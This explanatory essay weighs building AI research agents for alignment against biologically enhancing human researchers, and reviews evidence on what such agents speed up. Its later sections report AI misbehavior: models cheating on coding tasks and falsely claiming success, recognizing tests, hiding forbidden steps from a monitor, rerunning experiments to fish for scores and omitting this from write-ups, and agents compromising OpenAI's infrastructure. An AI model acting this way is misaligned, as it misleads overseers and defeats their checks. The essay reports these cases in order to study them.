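# Building AI Research Assistants for Alignment as a Capabilities Advance, Compared with Biological Enhancement

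## What is the argument, and which two routes does it compare?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Capabilities research tries to make AI systems able to do more, such as write longer programs or prove harder theorems. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, and some also aim to build superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any human. Nobody yet knows how to align such a system. One proposal is to speed up alignment research by having AI systems do much of it. Critics answer that this first requires building more capable AI, which brings the danger of an unaligned system closer. They would rather make human researchers more intelligent by biological means,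 since making a person smarter doesn't directly make AI more capable.

Both camps want alignment solved before AGI arrives, or at least before superintelligence does. One reason is that current alignment methods depend on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that rate well, which works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI conceded that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so its current techniques would fail on such systems. Another reason, which Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, is that alignment has no safe version of the usual engineering loop of releasing something, watching it break and repairing it. Researchers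 who wrongly judge a dangerous system to be safe may find out only after they have deployed it.

### Differential progress and externalities

If what matters is the order in which technologies arrive, a method that speeds up alignment research may still leave the world worse off, because it may speed up capabilities research more. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general idea differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) take low-emission energy as their model case, where the clean technology's timing relative to the dirty one is what counts.

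*Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, an essay on OpenAI's plans, gives an example in which solving alignment and building the first AGI each take ten years. Cutting the alignment time to one year while AGI still takes ten would be differential progress, and would probably reduce the risk of catastrophe. According to the essay, cutting both to one year would probably do net harm, because governments and regulators would have nine fewer years to prepare.

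Sorting technologies this way is harder than the definition suggests. Nielsen (2024) observes in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that Bostrom's own 2002 list of technologies worth promoting included both intelligence augmentation (making people smarter) and superintelligence, which Bostrom hoped would reduce the risks of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would put superintelligence on such a list today.

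In economics, an externality is an effect of an activity on people who have no part in it. A capabilities externality is the contribution that work done for another purpose, such as safety, makes to more capable AI. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) includes a checklist for researchers to assess whether their project advances safety only along with, or as a result of, advancing AI in general. A yes is some evidence against the project, but not decisive. OpenAI's early work on human feedback arguably had a capabilities externality, because a technique developed for alignment also produced a much more useful product. The company reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to those of a model without that training that was a hundred times larger.

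### The AI route

In March 2022 Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, proposed that the field aim for a minimal viable product (MVP) for alignment, borrowing the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. An alignment MVP is an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up the alignment of its successors. Leike started from the premise that a complete solution may be beyond the reach of human researchers. An MVP does not have to contain that solution, and it can help without being smarter than the best human experts, because software can work faster than they do and try many things at once.

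Leike also relied on the claim that it is easier to recognize a good idea than to have one. If that holds in alignment, a model could generate a hundred or a million proposals and people could pick the best. He thought the field had more promising projects than researchers to pursue them, so automation would let an organization turn computing power, and therefore money, into alignment progress. The system also would not need access to the open internet or the physical world.

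*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critical response, quotes him acknowledging the main danger, which is that a system very similar to an alignment MVP might speed up AI progress more than alignment progress, because the daily work of empirical alignment research is much like that of machine learning research in general.

The proposal became company policy that August. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) proposed training models with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate other models' work, and training them to do alignment research. Human researchers would gradually shift from writing most of the research to reviewing it. OpenAI had some early evidence that AI could help with reviewing, since people who saw a model's written criticisms of a summary found on average 50% more flaws in it. The company also wrote that "narrower" systems, with human-level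 ability only in the relevant fields, would be enough. But it acknowledged that even the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous if they were not properly aligned.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. The team's goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Later that month, in an interview for the podcast AXRP (episode 24, 2023), Leike said the team would then ask the automated researcher to work out how to align superintelligence.

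This looks circular, since the automated researcher has to be trustworthy before anyone can rely on its advice about trustworthiness. The proposed solution is to proceed in small steps. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute model the process as a sequence of agents. Researchers first confirm by other means that Agent 0 is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Copies of Agent 0 then work with people to find alignment techniques for a somewhat more capable Agent 1 and to estimate the probability that Agent 1 is scheming. If that probability is low enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which helps with Agent 2, and so on. The hope is that each gap in capability stays small enough for the current agent to handle, while people hand over a growing share of the work. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* adds that aligning the automated researcher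 has to be easier than aligning superintelligence, because otherwise the process replaces one hard problem with another just as hard.

Four years on, Bowkis and colleagues call this a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, and *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) reports that it is popular among safety-minded people in and around the frontier companies. Researchers have begun to try it on a small scale. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents worked on ten known alignment failures. OpenAI's public target has meanwhile broadened. According to Fortune (2026), the company now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. The same system might look for better alignment methods or for ways to build its own successor.

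### The biological route

Biological enhancement means raising the intelligence of living adults or future children by biological methods. The methods for future children are called reprogenetic. Parents and clinics would choose among embryos by their genomes, or scientists would edit those genomes. For adults, proposals include editing genes in the brain. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It, recruits scientists and funders for this work. It collects papers on all of these methods, along with speculation about brain–computer interfaces, which are electronic rather than biological.

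The idea of biological enhancement is older than the AI route. Writers on AI risk were already debating whether "intelligence amplification" or AI should come first when *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* appeared on the forum LessWrong. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, listed ways to improve the odds of what people then called "friendly" AI. His list included faster work on cognitive genomics, so that smarter people could take on the problem, along with direct technical research, better political institutions and the emulation of human brains on computers. Muehlhauser had doubts about the enhancement option, mainly because it might speed up all of science, including AI.

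Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, chose "AI first" in an early essay, saying he would be pleasantly surprised if enhanced people built a friendly AI before anyone else got the chance. He now says humanity should back off from AI and augment people instead. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, explain why in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They believe alignment is solvable in principle, but that today's researchers are not smart enough for their confidence in a solution to be good evidence that it works. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who could not tell a feeling of insight into turning lead into gold from knowledge of how to do it. They think people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were fooling themselves.

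Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected OpenAI's plan soon after it appeared. Their colleague Rob Bensinger reported that they were glad the company had published a plan but disagreed with its content, which he summed up as a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI". They think that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human scientists can't must be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody has a reliable way to check its answers. Enhanced people, by contrast, would keep ordinary human brains and emotions, so they would start out with roughly human motives.

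*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay by someone who works on human intelligence amplification, gives a further reason, which is that extra brainpower should help people trying to build safe AGI more than people who disregard safety. Those who disregard safety can fail many times and learn from each failure, while those trying to build safe AGI may get only one attempt and have to think things through instead of relying on trial and error.

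None of these writers expects enhanced researchers to win a race against the AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares write that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development" and that the companies have to stop first, because even greatly enhanced people might need years or decades. In an interview, Yudkowsky said his preferred ban would exempt AI built only for biology and not trained on internet text, which could help with the enhancement work. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has spent decades on how to hand philosophical problems to AI safely, thinks the most promising approach is to pause AI and pursue genetic enhancement. The enhanced people would then work out what makes philosophical reasoning reliable, along with the rest of AI safety, and either pass the remaining questions to a superintelligence or decide for themselves what to do next.

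### The argument in four premises

Both routes, building AI research assistants and biologically enhancing humans, hand alignment to researchers more able than today's. They differ in what has to be built along the way, and the case against the AI route depends on that difference. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* contains much of this case, and the comparison with enhancement comes from Yudkowsky, Soares and Dai. "Research agent" here means an AI system that reads, codes, runs experiments and writes up results with little supervision.

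1. AI help large enough to matter for alignment requires research agents that are more capable and more general than those that exist.
2. Making and using such agents brings dangerous AI sooner than it would otherwise come.
3. The time lost in this way costs more than the agents' help is worth.
4. Biological enhancement has no such cost built into it.

So, other things equal, biological enhancement is the better way to speed up alignment research relative to capabilities research.

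The first premise depends heavily on the words "large enough to matter". If a machine does a fraction *p* of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job goes at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Automating half the work therefore doubles the speed at best, and automating nine tenths multiplies it by ten. Leike has spoken of automated researchers doing thousands of years' worth of work every week. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* calculates that even one thousand years a week would require automating about 99.998% of the work. In its more modest scenario, an AI writes papers that would each take a person 100 hours, and a human researcher spends an hour checking each one, for a hundredfold gain. Its author expects perhaps a doubling from systems short of AGI.

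Premise 2 is about a counterfactual effect, the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. Building the agent can have this effect in two ways. Developers may have to advance AI to build it, and once they have it, they or others may use it for capabilities research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that automation could speed up both safety and capabilities research, and warns that capabilities could then advance faster than the safeguards.

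Whether that does more harm than good depends on the size of each effect, which premise 3 addresses. Suppose again that alignment and AGI are each ten years away. If research agents halve the time alignment needs to five years but bring AGI forward to year four, alignment still finishes a year too late. The risk is greater if some of the work needs serial time, meaning calendar time that extra researchers cannot shorten because each step has to wait for the one before. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* credits Soares with the point that some necessary parts of alignment may be like this.

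In premise 4, an externality is "built into" a technology when it follows from producing or using the technology itself. Selecting an embryo or treating an adult produces no model, training method or code that an AI company could use. An enhanced person may still decide to work on capabilities, but that effect depends on a later choice.

The main objections are each to a different part of this argument. Those who think narrow tools would be enough, as OpenAI suggested in 2022, reject the claim that useful help requires more capable general agents. Leike answered his own worry by rejecting premise 2. He argued that machine learning research is going to be automated anyway, so building an alignment MVP would not change the overall pace of AI.

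*Against racing to AGI* (2025) includes another reply, though it concludes that racing is a mistake. Some people who favor speed hold that alignment progress depends on having more capable AI, as something to study and as a source of researchers. If so, losing years without such systems would do little harm to alignment, and premise 3 would fail. Some people object to premise 4, arguing that a world with more very intelligent people will also have more very intelligent capabilities researchers.

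Someone can accept all four premises and still object that enhancement is too slow. This objection concerns the phrase "other things equal", because a method with no side effects on AI is of little use if AGI arrives before the enhanced researchers do.

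## Why would an assistant that is good at alignment research also advance AI in general?

Building a research agent for alignment can make AI in general more capable, and so can using it. Whatever makes a model a better researcher also tends to make it a better programmer and analyst. A company can then use the finished agent to develop AI. Either effect can occur without the other. A company still learns how to build the agent if only its alignment team uses it, and a company that bought the agent elsewhere can use it to design its next model.

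### What building the agent adds

To turn a language model into a research agent, the developer has to write software that lets it open files, run programs and keep track of a long task. The developer also has to collect problems to train and test it on, and get reinforcement learning to work on them. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this unglamorous, task-specific effort "shlep" and lists a shortage of it among the reasons automated alignment research might fail.

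Little of the effort that goes into building such an assistant is specific to alignment. An agent that can find the bug in an interpretability experiment, which examines what goes on inside a model, can also find bugs in a bank's payment software, and the bank will pay for that. The developer spends this revenue, and the investment it attracts, on chips and staff for the next model. Competitors also learn something from a working product, even if they never see the model's internals.

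Methods for checking an agent's work can also advance AI in general. Alignment researchers developed scalable oversight, a set of techniques in which AI helps people judge AI output, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Developers can train a model directly on any signal that distinguishes good work from bad, so better ways of judging work also improve training. Carlsmith therefore regards scalable oversight as central to capabilities research too. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* argues more broadly that many of the discoveries on the way to an aligned AGI would probably make it easier to engineer any kind of AGI.

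A safety team can keep its own contribution to advancing AI in general small. As Carlsmith points out, it doesn't have to speed up the arrival of research agents and can concentrate on getting a lot of use out of them once they exist. OpenAI's 2023 plan was more ambitious, since the company meant to build the automated researcher itself.

### One project, step by step

How much the finished agent can contribute to AI development depends on how much the two kinds of research require the same skills. One of Carlsmith's examples of empirical alignment research is a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned language models, or trained them further, on a dataset of insecure code, and the models became notably misaligned. Suppose a team wants to test whether the effect disappears when the dataset also contains secure code.

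| Step | What the alignment team does | Does a capabilities project need the same skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Literature | Finds earlier work on how narrow training changes a model's behavior elsewhere | Yes, with different papers |
| Hypothesis | Guesses that secure examples will keep the model well behaved | Partly. Both need good guesses about how training shapes models, but this team also needs an idea of what misalignment is |
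| Code | Writes scripts that assemble the datasets and start the training | Yes |
| Training run | Fine-tunes several copies of the model, fixes crashes, compares settings | Yes |
| Evaluation | Asks each copy unrelated questions and scores the answers for misalignment | Partly. Running the test takes the same skill, but deciding whether it really detects misalignment does not |
| Write-up | Plots the results and explains how far they apply | Mostly. The hard extra part is judging what they imply for later, more capable models |

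With different instructions, an agent that can do all of this could test whether adding mathematics problems to a training set makes a model better at physics.

Alignment mostly adds a need for judgment, and Bowkis and colleagues observe that even jobs that look mechanical require a lot of it. An agent that red-teams a model, or tries to provoke bad behavior, has to choose which behaviors to look for, build a situation in which they could appear, and interpret the model's response. Leike made a similar distinction in his AXRP interview. He expected machine learning in general to get very good at designing and running experiments automatically, while his own team's job would be to automate the decisions about what to work on, from broad research directions down to which script to run next.

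The overlap is smaller in theoretical work. Trying to define precisely what makes a system an agent, for example, involves no model training and few of the skills in the table. But Leike's team spent most of its time on non-theoretical work.

### What follows from the overlap

When Leike proposed the alignment MVP, he conceded that a developer aiming for one could end up with a system that speeds up AI development more than alignment research. He went further in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a defense of OpenAI's plan. His team spent most of its time looking at data, writing code, training models and looking at plots, and he argued that automating most of this work would require building a general-purpose machine learning researcher. Such a system could also work on making AI more capable, perhaps very quickly, and alignment research would have to keep up.

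Leike expected this automation to come regardless, and also argued that it would make effort easier to redirect. A company that finds its alignment techniques inadequate can assign more processors to alignment agents, which is easier than persuading colleagues to stop work they are excited about. This is an advantage when trained people are scarce. But the company can just as easily move processors from alignment to capabilities work, for example when a competitor releases a better model.

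*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* argues that anyone is highly unlikely to find a way to build an assistant that helps with alignment but not with AI research in general. It therefore uses the term "AI research assistant" rather than "alignment research assistant". Supposing OpenAI trained an assistant that could make progress on difficult interpretability problems, it asks whether the rest of the company could use the same model to speed up AGI, by how much, and whether it would.

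One reason is the breadth of knowledge that solving alignment probably requires: human goals and values, frontier machine learning engineering, and how to handle a process that may be working against you. These subjects are so different that a system good at all of them would already be close to an AGI. The author therefore expects superhuman AI to arrive soon after AI that can help with alignment, a field that still lacks its foundations.

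This argument is persuasive for an assistant that takes over the whole job. It is less persuasive for one that runs fine-tuning experiments under a researcher's direction, because that assistant needs no theory of human values. Unfortunately, the skills it does need are the ones in the table that overlap almost completely with those used in capabilities projects.

The essay describes two ways a company could try to avoid advancing AI in general. It could try to build a system that is better at alignment research than at capabilities research, or build one that is better at capabilities research and use it only for alignment. The author thinks the restricted-use plan could be good if carried out well, but that it would take a lot of security and operational competence. If the company has not explicitly committed to such a plan, product incentives will probably push it to speed up everything.

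### Why capabilities may gain more

Agents whose skills apply to both alignment and capabilities research don't necessarily do harm, since they might help alignment more. Suppose alignment needs *A* more years at today's pace and AGI needs *C*, and agents speed up the two by constant factors *a* and *c*. Alignment then comes first only if *A*/*a* is less than *C*/*c*, which means *a*/*c* must be greater than *A*/*C*. If alignment is twenty years away and AGI ten, the agents have to speed up alignment more than twice as much as capabilities. If they speed up both tenfold, alignment takes two years and AGI takes one, so AGI still comes first.

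*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* allows that a tool that speeds up capabilities more than alignment could still do net good, depending on which parts of alignment turn out to be hard. But it holds that an aligned AGI is much harder to build than an unaligned one, which probably makes *A* larger than *C*, and that it is hard to imagine how such a tool could do net good.

There are also reasons to expect *a* to be smaller than *c*, mainly that developers can automate work most easily when they can tell whether the machine did it well. Bowkis and colleagues follow Leike in placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Experts reliably agree on whether a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or coding an experiment, was done correctly. On a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, reasonable experts may disagree.

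Capabilities researchers can usually measure their target easily. They train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers would similarly need to measure whether a deployed model takes a misaligned action, but they cannot safely deploy a powerful model to find out. They instead measure proxies, such as performance on honesty tests or the behavior of weaker models, and must judge how well the results apply to the system they care about.

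People can do some fuzzy tasks well. They easily recognize a picture of a bus, for example, even though they find it hard to specify what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as combining evidence. Ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming would make a strong case if they were independent, but they could all be wrong at once if they assume the same theory of how models behave. Using AI agents makes this more likely, because copies of one model share their training and therefore their blind spots.

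Training can also hide mistakes, because rewarding an agent for work that reviewers approve of tends to remove only the kinds of error reviewers notice. Current models already misrepresent their work when a task is too hard for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These cases are fairly easy to catch, but an agent's assurance that a safety argument has no gaps is much harder to check because there is nothing specific to look at.

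Science has usually survived bad judgment because later experiments exposed it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travel through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* examines which kinds of AI research can rely on such correction. The more directly a test measures what you want to know, the more dangerous it may be. Giving a new drug straight to patients, for example, reveals far more about how it affects them than testing it on cells in a dish, but it may kill them. Fairly direct tests are tolerable in capabilities research because a failure mostly costs money. It's hard to judge a research idea at first, but benchmark scores or profits eventually show whether it was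 good. Alignment, however, may have no test that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

In response to Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai similarly argued that developers can ultimately check capabilities against revenue, or later against the world's output of chips and electricity, but can evaluate alignment only with fallible human judgment. Dai infers that capabilities research may be easier to automate as a matter of logic, which no amount of work on automating alignment would change. Carlsmith replied that he thinks this is very possible.

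In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) expects automation to speed up capabilities much more than alignment, for largely the same reasons. One of his examples is the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. When the benchmark came out in 2024, the best publicly reported model scored about 20%, and by early 2026 several models had passed 85%. Alignment has a few benchmarks, but none for properties such as not seeking power, which are hard even to define.

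A model may also behave well on an alignment test only because it recognizes the test. According to figures Lermen collects, Anthropic's Mythos model stated in about 1% of transcripts that it might be under evaluation, but probes of its internal state found signs of this awareness in 29%. When researchers suppressed the internal signal, the model behaved somewhat worse. An automated researcher could add to this problem by making a mistake that a person would be unlikely to make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test to the model taking it.

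Lermen adds that a model can't fake high performance. That is too strong, since models often try to cheat on coding tests. But people tend to discover the cheating once they use the program, and a developer can wait until then.

### The case on the other side

These arguments are about feedback, and none of them measures *a* or *c*. Some evidence suggests that judging research takes people much less effort than producing it. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* uses the example of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, where a paper typically takes more than a thousand hours to write and perhaps twelve to review. In an experiment there, separate committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But if a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, two committees choosing at random would agree about 62% of the time. Agreement between reviewers also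 doesn't show that they are right, which is what matters for a safety assessment. Leike himself wrote that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress.

Computing power may also limit capabilities research more than alignment research. Leike cited past trends in which the computing power used in AI doubled about every 3.4 months, while efficiency, which depends more on research, doubled only every 16 months. If progress comes mainly from more computing power, adding many AI researchers would speed it up less than one might fear. He gave this argument little weight because the trend might not last and somebody might discover a much better architecture. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments. This favors alignment, at least until researchers need to test how different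 ways of training a large model from scratch affect whether it schemes.

Carlsmith also replies more generally that hard-to-check work slows capabilities research too. The coding tasks on which models cheat are central to AI development. If a company asks its agents for an overall plan to build AGI, they may tailor it to the company's own mistaken ideas, and the plan will fail. Outside AI, companies want machines that can devise business strategies or find new approaches to curing cancer, which are also hard to evaluate. Solving the problem would therefore be very profitable, and Carlsmith expects the solutions to carry over to alignment, at least for agents that aren't scheming.

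How far an assistant's skills would carry over to AI research in general depends on the kind of alignment research it does. Carlsmith distinguishes three ways of evaluating research. In "number-go-up" work, people check whether some metric has improved. In "normal science", such as biology, they interpret experiments and test predictions, or check the mathematics. In "conceptual" work, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can do little more than think and argue. Capabilities research includes a lot of number-go-up work as well as normal science. Much of alignment research is normal science, and it has the advantage that experiments on models run at computer speed. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating that part. He is more worried about conceptual alignment research, such as identifying new threats or making the overall case that a system is safe, because people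 have a poor record of settling conceptual disputes.

He proposes automating the empirical part and using it to improve how the rest is checked. Agents could run many experiments on scalable oversight. In one of his examples, developers keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, can use the model to reproduce those results. If an oversight method worked there, researchers would have more reason to trust it on conceptual questions about alignment.

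Carlsmith admits that this reassurance has limits. If an agent's error ruins a training run, the company can start again, but an error in the safety case for a dangerous model might leave no chance to do so. Companies may also automate AI development long before they turn to biology. The methods alignment needs may then arrive late, or only with systems powerful enough to pose a much greater risk of scheming.

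His reply doesn't remove the externality either. If companies learn to check fuzzy work because it is profitable, they will have better agents for almost everything, including alignment and AI development. The empirical research he would automate first also overlaps most with capabilities research, so the agents that do it could run a capabilities lab's experiments with little retraining.

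## What have research agents been measured to speed up?

Researchers have tested agents on both alignment and capabilities work, but they measured the results in different units, so it is hard to compare *a* and *c*, the factors by which agents speed up each. The most detailed evidence on alignment comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which agents worked on ten known failures, looking for training methods that make a model misbehave less. The study was done in a fellowship program at Anthropic.

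### Agents that repair known alignment failures

Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks, so they could use scores rather than someone's judgment to determine whether a repair worked. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose Anthropic model, and tried to repair small, openly available models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Four agents began each run by searching the literature and writing a survey of existing methods. Five researcher agents then worked in parallel on one failure for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving. In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of everything tried so far, searched the web, ranked a few ideas and wrote up the best one as a short paper. It had to write the paper before training, so that it couldn't make up a rationale after seeing the result. A monitor, also running on Opus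 4.8, read the code and blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their scores and code and could build on each other's work. This procedure is called hill-climbing because the agents keep looking for changes that raise the score.

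Each failure had three to five benchmarks, with 1 as a perfect score. For each benchmark the program calculated how much of the gap to perfection the training had closed:

closed = (score after training − score before training) / (1 − score before training)

A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents' target was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.1 on the third, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the score is zero. The program also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

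| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap the best method closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Games a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Lies under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Treats people differently because of their demographic group | 60% |
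| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Does harm or acts covertly for an advantage it doesn't need | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Sounds confident when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer to agree with the user | 26% |

Each of the ten failures had one more benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten of these benchmarks. The repaired models also did better on almost every failure in Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke misbehavior over several turns of conversation. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Agents that optimized against only one benchmark, instead of several, found nothing that generalized.

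To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers all had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and they could spend up to eight hours developing an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. People came closest on deception, where their best idea closed more than half the gap. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap, and the agents' best method closed 67%. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five of them cost about $130 for 6.4 hours, not counting processors. Eight hours of a researcher's time, at $150 an hour, cost $1,200.

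This comparison favors the agents. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents could see their scores and keep trying for two days. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If the program scored 150 equally good methods with a typical random error of three percentage points, the luckiest one would look about eight points better than it is. An error of that size would explain more than half of the agents' lead on sycophancy, where people closed 12%, but little of their lead on jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labor rather than as a direct contest. People would choose what to measure, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine them.

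In another test, they started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The scores were similar. Both groups read the same survey of earlier work and relied on it heavily, so the result doesn't mean that human ideas are dispensable. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed one approach from a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, an established technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

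The most important limit is that all ten failures were already measurable. Other researchers had discovered over several years that models deceive people and worked out how to test for it, so the agents didn't have to. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the repairs survive extensive later training on other tasks, as repairs to a commercial model would have to.

Chen and colleagues expected some cheating because earlier work on automated researchers, including Wen and colleagues (2026), had found agents prone to it. They searched the transcripts behind 1,601 proposed methods and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. In others, it imitated the benchmark in its training data or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of the 39 was among the methods they reported as best, but they note that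 the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Another experiment resembled the plan in which each model helps align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet could write training data but couldn't change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit with only about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet's result is impressive, but it was working directly toward that audit score, and the audit covered only the same ten failures.

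Chen and colleagues expect agents to make slower progress on harder problems. Half-hour training runs let agents try hundreds of ideas, but some failures may appear only when a model works by itself for days, and testing a fix could then take many long runs. They worry that alignment would improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

### What agents do inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published detailed records of how its own researchers use agents. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less total time than the human staff worked.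 Researchers who ran experiments were also running more of them than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, although the available computing power had grown too.

These figures measure activity, so an agent that runs all day and fails adds as much to the 3.1 as one that succeeds. OpenAI published more on success rates in a November follow-up. In October, agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The rate varied a lot with the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

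Agents still often need human help with longer tasks. According to the September report, someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than these measures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. This is the 1/(1 − *p*) limit from the first section.

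OpenAI doesn't separate alignment from capabilities in the September figures. It counts everyone in the research organization and sorts the agents' work by activity, such as writing code or analyzing results, so debugging a test for deception falls in the same category as debugging a new training method. The report does say that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher.

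The report also describes how quickly the company moved computing power when it had to. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release for two weeks. From then until August 6, most of the computing power for Astra, its newest class of model, went to testing safety and security improvements. On August 7 the company restricted Astra further because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, Astra's share of processors in the workloads OpenAI analyzed fell by 59%, but experiments on other models absorbed about 85% of the loss. Computing power was as easy to move as Leike had expected, but it moved to experiments on other models as well as to safety work.

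### Can agents invent a new technique?

Most of the tasks in OpenAI's records are parts of a larger project that a person has planned. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether agents could do a whole capabilities project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing one. Human researchers had recently published such a method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

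Neither Sol's method nor Fable's came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when the two were compared at similar running times and gains from breaking the rules were excluded, and even that seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable's method didn't improve performance at all.

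Both agents made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, the trick that Chen and colleagues found most often. In its notes, Fable described these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. People therefore had to check everything the agents reported, which took some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

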